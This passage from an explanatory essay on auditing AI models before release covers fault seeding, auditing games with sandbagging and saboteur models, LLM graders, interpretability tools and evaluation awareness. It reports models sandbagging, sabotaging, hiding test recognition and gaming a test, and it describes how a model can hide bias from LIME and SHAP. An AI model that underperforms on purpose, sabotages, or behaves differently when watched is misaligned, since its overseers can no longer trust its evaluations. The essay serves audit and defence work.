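| Prompts about a plan | 214 people recruited online | Yes |
| Evidence for and against a prediction | 10 practitioners | No |
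| Showing a system's gaps | Practitioners and users, in a design exercise | No |

Practitioners have therefore not tried the designs with the best evidence. Two studies described earlier provide some of the missing evidence, though neither set out to test these theories. In the 2024 experiment, the practitioners who did best had to write code or open a hint before they saw a chart, which resembles a forcing function. The image-workflow checker, which helped experienced users find faults, gave them a check that took little effort.

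Crowd workers differ from engineers in ways that could push the results in either direction. They know less about the subject and have less at stake, so a prompt may help them more. But researchers can exclude careless participants, while a release team can't exclude an inattentive colleague. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate.

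None of these experiments shows whether the benefits last. The meal task took about 15 minutes, the mazes about 20 and the writing tasks about an hour, and nobody tested the participants again weeks later. With repeated use, people might learn to ask the questions without a prompt, or to answer the prompt without thinking. The Assumptions prompt accepted any answer, including one picked from a short list, so someone who saw it every day could soon dismiss it in a few seconds. A team using these prompts could record how long people spend on them, and change or remove the ones that reviewers start clicking through.

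## How can a team find out whether it would catch a bad output?

A team that adopts one of these designs still won't know how many faults its reviewers miss. If the reviewers report three problems in a new model, the model may have only those three or it may have thirty more. One way to find out is to use planted errors, which are known faults that somebody adds to data, a model or an output to measure how many of them the reviewers catch.

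### Estimating the faults nobody found

Software engineers were planting errors by the 1970s. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits the suggestion to H. D. Mills and compares it with the way wildlife specialists count fish. A textbook chapter, *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), gives a formula that amounts to this:

real faults in total ≈ real faults found ÷ share of planted faults found

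Suppose somebody plants 10 faults in a program, and reviewers find 4 of them along with 6 real ones. If they also caught 40% of the real ones, the program had 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 real faults, and 9 are still hidden.

With counts this small, the estimate is very rough. It would have been 12 if the reviewers had found one more planted fault, and 20 if they had found one fewer. Finding four of ten planted faults is compatible with a long-run catch rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, which would put the total between 8 and about 50.

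The formula also assumes that planted and real faults are equally hard to find. *Fault-Based Testing* illustrates this with a lake containing trout and chub. Officials tag 1,000 chub and release them. Anglers later catch 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged ones, so the lake has about 6,000 untagged chub. The officials can use the tagged chub to estimate the number of trout only if both fish are equally easy to catch.

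In the example, if the planted faults stand out, reviewers might catch 40% of them but only 20% of the real ones. There would then be 30 real faults, with 24 still hidden instead of 9. If reviewers caught 80% of the real ones, only one or two would remain hidden.

Andrews (2005) examined this assumption in ordinary programs. Small changes generated by software were about as hard to find as real faults, but faults planted by hand seemed harder. If the same held for AI models, hand-planted faults would make a team too pessimistic about its ability to catch real ones. Difficulty also varies a lot between kinds of fault, as it did in the 2020 notebook sessions, so a team should calculate a separate catch rate for each kind it plants.

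Another version of the method needs no planted faults. Two reviewers examine the same program without speaking to each other. The team then estimates the total number of faults by multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the number of faults on both. In the Air Force report's example, a program has 100 faults, one reviewer finds 20 and the other finds 25. If 5 faults are on both lists, the estimate is 20 × 25 ÷ 5 = 100, which is correct. With 6 in common it falls to 83, and with 4 it rises to 125. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers find mainly the easy faults, and too high if they work in such different ways that their lists share few faults.

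### Fictitious guns in real suitcases

Airports routinely use threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and afterwards notifies the screener that the threat was fictitious. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe this mainly as a way to train screeners and monitor their performance. It may also help screeners find real threats, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, studies have found lower detection rates when 2% of images contain a target than when 50% do.

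Becker and colleagues tested the idea with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary screens contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens that all contained a T, and pointed it out after each answer, the students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two target letters, adding screens with planted targets raised the share of targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%.

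The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In one version, students looked for both T and O, but every planted target was the same letter. They got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that planting targets drew students' eyes towards shapes like the letter they had seen most often but did not make them look at more of the screen, which may explain the difference.

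A release team might have 500 test conversations to read, including 5 unsafe ones. Adding 50 planted unsafe ones would raise the unsafe share from 1% to 10%. But if all 50 contain dangerous medical advice, the reviewers may get no better at noticing flattery. Reading a conversation is also very different from searching for a letter, so the team would have to test whether planting conversations helps at all.

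Other remedies have worked less well. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which making people wait before responding did not eliminate the problem, although a 30-second wait helped people in the meal experiment described earlier. Evidence on using two searchers is mixed.

### Does the explanation depend on the model?

Teams can test their tools as well as their reviewers. A common tool for image classifiers is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a prediction. A map that outlines a dog looks convincing even if the method only traced the outlines in the picture and never used the model.

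In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed randomising the model to see whether the explanation changes. They illustrate the logic with a model that has two inputs:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The weights w₁ and w₂ show how strongly the output responds to each input, so they are an explanation. Suppose testers replace weights of 3 and 1 with random values, 0.5 and 2. The second input now has the stronger effect, so a method that still ranks the first input higher can't be describing this model. In a neural network, testers can randomise all the weights at once or one layer at a time. They can also shuffle the labels in the training data, train a new model on the shuffled data and compare its explanations with the original ones.

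Some popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Their maps did not depend on what the model had learned, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Both methods alter the model's gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would change the output. By contrast, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that does not alter gradients, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, responded to randomisation.

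*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later criticized this test, showing that its outcome depends on the task. Its images contained two objects, only one of which determined the right label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps looked different from those of a random model. A method that fails the test once may therefore still be useful, and one that passes may still be wrong, since an explanation can change with the model without being correct.

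For a small model of census data, the check could take minutes. An analyst would shuffle the incomes among the people in the table, retrain the model and redraw the charts. The inputs should then appear much less important. SHAP should pass this check, but the check wouldn't reveal the false spike at age 38, which came from the data. Catching the rearranged charts in the 2020 survey would require another test, such as changing the top-ranked input for a few people to see whether their predictions change.

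### How a biased model can look harmless

Randomisation tests whether an explanation method responds to the model, but a dishonest developer can still build a model that misleads a method that passes this test. LIME, a popular post-hoc method, explains a prediction by making many altered copies of a case, recording the model's output for each and fitting a simple formula to the results. Software that approximates SHAP values also tries invented combinations of inputs, some of them implausible, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

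*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how somebody could hide a model's bias from these two tools, which rely heavily on invented cases to explain a model's decisions. The paper's model has a detector that predicts whether a case is real or invented, and it sends apparently real cases to a biased part and the rest to a harmless part. A lender could in principle use such a model to reject real applicants because of their race, while LIME and SHAP attribute the decisions to something innocuous.

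Lakkaraju and Bastani chose their false explanation, but this false explanation comes from standard software that the auditor may have run. The risk is greatest when a team buys a model or audits someone else's, since a team has little reason to build a model to fool itself. *SHLIME* (2025) is one later attempt to make explanations resist the attack. An auditor can also compare decisions on real applicants who differ in race but are otherwise similar, because the biased part of the model has to handle those cases.

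### Looking for a flaw that somebody trained in

In a blind auditing exercise, one team trains a flaw into a language model and another team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, tries to find it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a post by Anthropic researchers, says these exercises address a question that ordinary audits leave open: "Did our audit catch everything?" Marks and colleagues proposed the method in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Human auditors can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, and there aren't enough experts to run it with many teams, so each result comes from a few people.

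Two later exercises had very different results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used models trained to perform worse on some tests than they could, which might lead a developer to underestimate their abilities. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) used versions of Claude trained to sabotage Anthropic's work.

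| Exercise | Flawed models | Examiners' time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, practice round | 2 of 5 | 40 person-hours | Missed one flawed model |
| Taylor and colleagues, main round | 2 of 5 | 160 person-hours | Classified 1 of 5 models correctly |
| Same models, with permission to train them | 2 of 5 | 80 more person-hours | Classified 2 of 5 correctly |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 5 | Up to 2 hours for one person, using results from automated tests | Classified all 5 correctly |

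Taylor and colleagues' examiners did worse than coin tosses, which would get 2.5 models right on average. In the main round, they suspected all three harmless models, two of which had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. They were confident that only one model was fit to deploy, and it was one of the flawed ones.

When the examiners were allowed to train the models, training on a single correct worked answer was enough to bring out a flawed model's hidden ability, though it sometimes improved harmless models too. The examiners ran out of time before they could try this on every task. A later analysis indicates that they would probably have caught the second flawed model if they had done so, but the researchers knew the answers by then.

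Treutlein and colleagues' three saboteur models had not been trained to hide what they did. The auditor, who does a similar job before real releases, worked from about 2,100 automated test conversations per model. The software's summaries and average scores revealed only one saboteur, because clear evidence in single conversations was hard to see among thousands of others. The auditor found the other two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A release team that sees only average scores could miss the same kind of evidence.

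The two results are compatible, since open sabotage is easier to notice than deliberate underperformance. Both may overstate how well the examiners would do at work, because about half the models were flawed and the examiners knew they were looking for flawed models. If the findings about rare targets carry over, people who have audited twenty sound models in a row will be less alert when they audit the next one.

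How a flaw is planted also affects how easily an audit finds it. Sheshadri and colleagues' AI auditor, using their best prompting tool, identified the hidden habit in more than 80% of attempts when the models had learned it from documents describing it. The tool helped much less when the models had learned the habit from example conversations. A developer that planted flaws only through documents could greatly overestimate how well its audits work.

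Some planted flaws rarely show up in a model's behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the models from that collection, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its planted habit on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an unaltered model did. Examiners who miss a flaw that rarely appears will look worse than they are, so whoever plants a flaw should first confirm that it shows up.

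Faults are easier to plant in small models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, took models that predict outcomes after a stroke and added faults directly to the predictions. One kind of fault lowered the predicted risk for a subgroup of patients, for example from 50% to 27%. They mixed 24 faulty copies with 8 clean models and gave them to an AI auditor, which found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. But 60% of the reported problems that the researchers could check failed the check, and the auditor also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. A test like this needs clean models because an auditor that flagged everything would otherwise score very well.

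### Fitting a test into a short schedule

Suppose a team has ten days to test a chatbot, and its reviewers plan to read 500 conversations at a minute each. A colleague who isn't reviewing could write 20 faulty conversations the week before, five for each of four kinds of fault seen in earlier releases. Another colleague checks that each one contains the intended fault. Software mixes the 20 into the queue, and the list of planted conversations stays hidden until the reviewers have finished. This adds 20 minutes of reading and perhaps a day of preparation. Afterwards the team must remove the planted conversations from its records so nobody mistakes them for real failures.

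Training a flaw into a language model takes longer, so it is better done between launches, on an older model. A quicker option is to put the flaw in the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation starts. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws this way to train AI auditors. They needed models without planted flaws as well, to keep false alarms low.

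If reviewers find no real faults, the seeding formula gives an estimate of zero, however few of the planted faults they caught, because zero divided by any share is zero. The team can still use the catch rate to work out how much finding nothing lowers the chance of a defect. In the earlier invented example, a model had a 10% chance of containing a serious defect. If reviewers would catch such a defect 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance only to about 8%. At a catch rate of 60% it falls to about 4%, and at 90% to about 1%. The team should decide beforehand how low a catch rate would make it read the conversations again.

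### Cost, gaming and false comfort

Lack of time is a strong reason not to run a full auditing exercise. The main round of Taylor and colleagues' exercise took the equivalent of four people working a full week, which an evaluator with three days before a launch can't spare. Lack of time is a much weaker reason not to add a few conversations to a queue that people have to read anyway.

Gaming is harder to prevent. At airports, a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard may have to attend remedial training. If managers judged model reviewers this way, the reviewers would have a reason to learn what planted faults look like. A reviewer who recognised the style of the person writing them could catch every planted fault and still miss the real ones. Changing who writes the faults, adapting them from real incidents, and scoring the team instead of each person should make this harder.

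A good result can also mislead. A team that catches only 85% of such faults would still find all 20 planted ones about once in 26 tries. More importantly, people plant only the faults they can think of. Sycophancy was not on OpenAI's list in April 2025, so probably nobody there would have planted it. Comparing two reviewers' independent lists can help, because the lists can include faults nobody anticipated, provided at least one reviewer notices them.

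Planting faults occasionally exposes a real one. *Fault-Based Testing* describes planting small faults in a program that one of the textbook's writers used regularly and believed to be correct. One test should have distinguished a damaged copy from the original, but both gave the same output because the original was already failing in the same way.

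## Can automated evaluation keep understanding in step with releases?

The auditor who identified all three saboteur models had far more test conversations than one person could read, so software had to read them first. Developers now use AI to grade a model's outputs, question the model, translate its internal activity into text, and search for models that are easier to interpret. Whether understanding can keep pace with releases depends on how much work these tools leave for people and on what they miss.

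### The reading left for people

The simplest form of automation is a grading model. A developer writes a rubric and sends it to the grader with one transcript at a time. Under the rubric, a transcript might count as unsafe if the assistant helps somebody make a weapon. The grader returns a verdict or a score, and people read the transcripts it flags.

Suppose 100,000 transcripts include 100 bad ones (0.1%), and an automated grader catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 90 bad transcripts and 999 harmless ones, so people have 1,089 to read. At three minutes each, that takes about 54 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for reading everything.

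Reviewers spend most of the 54 hours on harmless transcripts. A grader that caught 99% of the bad ones would hardly change the workload, but cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would reduce it to under ten hours. Screening may also make reviewers more alert, because about one flagged transcript in twelve is bad, compared with one in a thousand before screening. In the search experiments described earlier, people found more of the targets when targets were more common.

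The ten bad transcripts that the grader missed are a harder problem, because nobody reads them. A team could read 1,000 of the unflagged transcripts at random, but that would take another 50 hours and would have about a 90% chance of finding no bad ones. Planting faults is a way to estimate what a grader misses with much less work. However, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the grader's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections that don't account for how unreliable the grader is.

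### Nine graders, about two opinions

An obvious remedy is to use several graders from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether one sentence in each pair implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

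The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the nine had made their mistakes independently, the vote should have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent graders would be expected to do this less than once. A standard formula converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

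Here k is the number of graders and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine graders with a correlation of 0.391 give 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more graders with the same correlation could not raise this figure above about 2.6.

Kohli chose a third of the pairs from those people had disagreed about most, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. This selection probably lowers the accuracy figures, but shared difficulty explained little of the gap between the panel and independent graders.

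The screening example shows what this would require of a release team. In the last two rows of the table, people read a transcript if either of two graders flags it, and each grader has the same error rates as before.

| Screen | Transcripts to read | Hours | Bad transcripts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 1,089 | 54 | 10 |
| Two graders with independent errors | 2,087 | 104 | 1 |
| Two graders with errors correlated at 0.39 | 1,697 | 85 | 5 |

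The second grader is still useful, but it catches only about half of the first grader's misses, rather than the nine tenths it would catch if their errors were independent. A team that assumed independence would believe it had missed one bad transcript when it had missed five.

A grader can also make the same mistakes as the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because a grader marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. They underrate more accurate models. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes the risk for clinical text, where a GPT model may give high marks to another GPT model's errors because neither can detect them.

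Human-checked answers can correct for some of this. But Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a grader is no more capable than the model it grades, no statistical correction can reduce the number of human-checked answers needed by more than half. This limit will often apply to a developer's newest model, since there may be no better model to grade it.

### Agents that question the model

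Grading works only on existing transcripts, but an auditing agent can produce new ones. Petri, a tool that Anthropic researchers released in October 2025, starts with a short written instruction describing a situation to test. An auditor model turns this into a conversation, plays the user, and makes up the results of any software tools that the tested model tries to use. Petri then scores the transcript for worrying behaviour. *ANCHOR* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already used auditing agents before releasing Claude Opus 4. It also warns that an auditor that refuses to play a malicious user, or plays one badly, will make a model look safer than it is.

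The scenarios limit what an agent can find. In the tests with hidden habits, Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri with 106 standard instructions and gave a second agent summaries of the 50 most worrying transcripts. That agent found the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for an agent without summaries. But it found a bias about animal welfare in only 37 attempts, compared with 60 for the agent without them. Half of the agents that read the summaries asked their own questions about ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the other agents almost never raised. Many of Petri's standard scenarios involve chances to commit sabotage, so the summaries drew the agents' attention to the wrong subject.

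This helps explain why agents with summaries did slightly worse overall than those without. The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think stronger agents may make better use of their tools. Even so, a release team should not assume from a long automated report that the audit was broad.

### Turning internal activity into text

Much of what a model computes never appears in its answers. A natural language autoencoder tries to recover some of it using two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives the activations from one point in a text and writes a description of them. The second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

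Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Reading the transcripts alone would not have revealed these cases. The researchers checked their findings with other methods.

However, the reward does not require the description to be true. Training does little to discourage a false detail if the second copy can still rebuild the numbers from the description. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) also cites evidence that descriptions can reflect the describing model's prior knowledge instead of information from the activations.

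Activation oracles answer questions about a model's activations instead of describing them freely. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found that these oracles matched or beat the best earlier interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks. It would also help to know how far to trust each answer, but the usual ways of measuring a language model's confidence were designed for models running normally, whereas an oracle runs with another model's activations added to its own, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out.

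Tools like these have changed what interpretability researchers work on. Anthropic's team used to aim for a full account of how a network produces its behaviour. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a full account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. Another is that the team needs to explain incidents, including attacks by Claude models on real computer systems.

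A third reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on the new tools, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence. A release team can therefore use them to decide what to investigate, but shouldn't end an investigation because a tool's description is reassuring.

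Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that his team learned little from sparse autoencoders while judging them by how well they reconstructed a model. When the team tried them on practical tasks, the autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations but worse than simpler methods at detecting something the researchers already had in mind.

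Some researchers remain more hopeful about reading networks directly. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses work by the company Goodfire, which found that most neurons it examined had a single identifiable role and that automated explanations could predict their behaviour. Nobody outside the largest developers can tell whether this holds for those developers' unpublished designs. Lack of access also makes most of these tools hard for outside evaluators to use because, as Orgad and colleagues note, the methods usually work directly on a model's internals.

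### Searching for models that are easier to read

For tables of data, a team can instead use AI to look for a model that needs less explaining. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, had coding agents invent such models by repeating four steps:

1. The agent rewrites the code for a type of model.
2. Software trains the model on 65 datasets and measures its predictions.
3. GPT-4o reads only a printed description of a trained model and answers questions about it, such as what it would predict for a given case.
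4. The agent sees both scores and tries another idea.

One of the resulting models, HingeEBM, predicted almost as well as the best model in the comparison. GPT-4o correctly answered 71% of the questions about HingeEBM and 17% of those about the best predictor. In a separate test, AI agents analysed 13 datasets, and the new models raised the quality of their analyses by 8% to 73%, with the largest gain for the weakest agent. GPT-4o also graded these analyses, though it could compare them with work by human experts.

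Some of the search agents cheated by putting answers to the test questions into the printed description. Singh and colleagues exposed this with 157 questions the agents had never seen. A company that chose models by this kind of score would also need to keep some questions secret.

The descriptions can also be incomplete. HingeEBM prints one slope for each input but makes its predictions with a more detailed formula. For the census model, a single slope for age would omit the false spike at 38, even if the detailed formula had learned the spike and used it in predictions. The printout is therefore closer to a post-hoc explanation than to a true glass-box model, and readers need to know what it leaves out.

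Singh and colleagues did not test whether people understand the new models any better. A fully automated analysis may need only an agent that interprets a model correctly, but a person who has to approve a release will still depend on that agent's account of the model.

### When a model recognises a test

More automated testing will not help if the model behaves differently during tests. For example, a model might misbehave in 1% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, misbehaviour will appear in only 0.1% of them. Running ten times as many tests would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be a tenth of the true rate.

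Nanda reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored a perfect 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, but was much better than earlier models at noticing that it was being tested. Researchers compared its activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. This seemed to stop it from treating the tests as tests, and made them useful again. The remedy was simple, but it required access to the model's internals and someone to question the perfect score.

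A team can't measure how often a model recognises a test just by counting how often it says so, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts in one evaluation. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured recognition by showing models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. They found that frontier models can often tell the two apart, but that the models' ranking could change depending on which model had written the ordinary transcripts. Their software also lets a team check how recognisable its own tests are.

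Models that recognise a test do not always behave differently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which similar changes had at most small effects on models' answers. Developers therefore need to measure the effect for each model. Test recognition also makes it harder to tell how much training has improved a model. *The Evaluation Differential* describes training by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the reduction may have come from models recognising the tests.

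### Do experts get the hard cases?

Optimists reply that automation doesn't have to be perfect, because it can handle routine cases and free experts for the hard ones. The saboteur exercise supports them, since automated scores led the auditor to the conversations that settled two of the three cases. So does the audit of Opus 4.6, where a text readout showed researchers something that the transcripts did not. But neither example shows what the same experts would have found if they had spent their time differently.

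The reply also assumes that software can identify which cases are hard. One common approach is to send people the cases on which graders disagree. In Kohli's main test, all nine graders agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. If experts had checked the other 681 pairs and made no mistakes, they would have removed about nine tenths of the panel's errors, but they would have had to read two thirds of the material. They would read less if fewer cases were ambiguous, but they would still miss the errors on which all the graders agreed.

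Passing difficult cases to a different kind of grader may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of automated judge tended to make the same mistakes, so the second added little. Kohli mentions a method by Jung and colleagues (2025) that has mathematical guarantees and uses a grader's confidence to decide when to ask a person. Such guarantees generally assume that new cases resemble those used to set up the method, which is least certain when a developer has just trained a new type of model.

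Experts who receive an AI-written report may also accept it too readily. In the experiments described earlier, AI commentary increased people's sense of understanding a chart, and people who began an essay with a chatbot added few arguments of their own. Neither experiment involved auditors, who have more reason to be suspicious. Linking every claim in a report to a transcript would at least make the claims easy to check.

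OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that its agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for the systems that run finished models. Checking a training run is part of examining a model, so this is a promising area for automation. But a 79% success rate removes less than 79% of the work, because somebody has to find out which checks went wrong.

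The same agents also speed up the building of new models. Suppose examining a model takes people 500 hours, and agents can do 400 hours of that work almost instantly. People still have to do the other 100 hours, so examination becomes at most five times faster. If agents make development ten times faster, examination will fall behind unless the company also hires more examiners.

Outsiders can't currently tell which is growing faster. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and gives a first set of figures for Anthropic. It would also be useful to publish how many hours people spend reading transcripts before each release. In the screening example, screening ten times as many transcripts would require about 545 hours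 of reading, unless the graders' false alarms also became rarer.

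## Which organisational rules protect time for examination?

Teams are likely to skip the hours of reading that examination requires if a launch can go ahead without them. Some organisations have rules that delay a release until people have finished certain work, or that give someone the power to stop it. How much time such a rule protects depends largely on who can override it and on whether people do the work or only record that they did.

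### Error budgets

Engineers who run large online services face a similar conflict. Developers want to release new features, but changes break things, and Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, blames them for roughly 70% of outages. An error budget settles the argument before it starts. The business chooses a target, for example that the service should work 99.9% of the time, and the remaining 0.1% is the budget. Over 30 days, the service may therefore fail for

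30 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes

Developers may use these minutes however they like, and O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* describes using them all on risky launches as the ideal. If a faulty release takes the service down for 30 minutes, 13.2 minutes remain. If the next one causes a 15-minute outage, the team has exceeded its allowance and launches stop.

Thurgood's example is a game service that its developers update every day. Once failures over the past four weeks exceed the budget, the team may release only security fixes and repairs for the most urgent faults until the service is back within its target. If people dispute the calculation, the chief technology officer decides. The team must also work on reliability if it stayed within its budget only because it had put failures in the wrong category.

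The main attraction of an error budget is that nobody has to volunteer to stop a launch. Dave left his company partly because he expected to have to do that without protection. An error budget would have given him a number to point to and an agreement his managers had already made. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* claims that error budgets "eliminate the structural tension" between the engineers who run a service and the developers who change it. But Google promotes the method, and an example policy does not compare teams with and without one. Google's *Implementing SLOs* also lists conditions that many release teams would not meet. Everyone with a stake in the product must have approved the target, the people responsible must think it achievable, and the organisation must have committed to acting on the result.

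### Could a model have an error budget?

Software can usually detect a failed server request, but a flattering answer or a wrong diagnosis may trigger no error, so somebody has to look for it. Suppose a team wants at least 99.9% of conversations to be free of serious faults. If reviewers read 3,000 random conversations and find no serious faults, they can be about 95% confident that the model meets the target, provided they would recognise every fault. This takes 50 hours at one minute per conversation. If they catch only 60% of faults, they need to read 5,000 conversations for the same confidence, which takes 83 hours.

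Error budgets suit services that can fail a little and recover. Faults in a model also differ in severity far more than minutes of downtime do, so a clumsy sentence and instructions for a weapon shouldn't count against the same budget. A team could set a separate budget for each kind of fault and allow none of the worst kind, but releases would then freeze only after the first disaster, which is too late.

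An error budget measures performance, so a team could stay within one for a year without learning why its model works or where it would fail.

A budget for missed faults would come closer to measuring understanding. A company might allow two serious faults per quarter that users discover before its testers do. A third would stop new releases, apart from repairs, until the team found out why its tests missed them. Alternatively, the company could stop releases whenever reviewers caught less than an agreed share of planted errors. Both rules are only sketches, and there is no evidence yet that they work. The first would also give the team a reason to call serious faults minor, so somebody outside the team would have to classify them.

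### What a checklist can and can't do

A simpler rule delays a release only until somebody has completed a checklist. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed a checklist for fairness in AI with 48 practitioners. Many of the practitioners worked in places where fairness depended on individuals who cared about it, and they thought a checklist could turn these personal efforts into a normal procedure and give those individuals some backing. They wanted it to fit into their existing work and start discussions, but worried that colleagues would just tick the boxes. The study did not test whether teams that use a checklist find more faults.

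There is better evidence from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared deaths before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced it. Urbach and colleagues (2014) did the same for 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the provincial government had required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

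| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations studied | About 7,700 | About 216,000 |
| Deaths before the checklist | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% |

Deaths fell by almost half in the first study. In Ontario they fell by about a twelfth, which could easily be chance. The Ontario result is compatible with a real fall of up to a fifth, so it rules out an effect close to the first study's but doesn't show that the checklist was useless there.

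One explanation is that a mandate gets people to fill in a checklist without getting them to use it. Ontario's hospitals reported using theirs in well over 90% of operations, but a nurse can tick "team introduced themselves" while the surgeon is still washing. In the first study, local teams had chosen to take part and trained their colleagues. Another explanation is that Ontario had less to gain, because its death rate was already less than half that in the first study and its hospitals may already have been doing most of the items. The first study also had no comparison hospitals, so something other than the checklist may have caused part of the improvement.

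These studies don't settle whether mandates make checklists less effective, but they give good reason not to treat completion rates as evidence of careful work. A release team could reduce the problem by asking for answers that somebody can check. A reviewer can tick "Have you read the test conversations?" without opening any of them, but "Which three conversations worried you most, and why?" is hard to answer without reading some.

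### Gates in company safety frameworks

A release gate is a condition that a model must meet before a company may release it. The largest developers describe theirs in published safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve of these frameworks. Nine included conditions for halting a planned deployment, eight included conditions for halting development, and nine covered when or how often to test.

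Most of these gates depend on what a model can do, such as help somebody make a biological weapon. A model that its developers barely understand can therefore pass if its capabilities fall below the threshold. The gates differ in who decides and in what happens when a competitor releases first.

| | OpenAI, from April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts, who write a risk report that colleagues criticise |
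| Who decides | Company leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who oversees the decision | A committee of the board | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors |
| What a competitor can change | OpenAI may loosen its requirements | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, says that OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met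 them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

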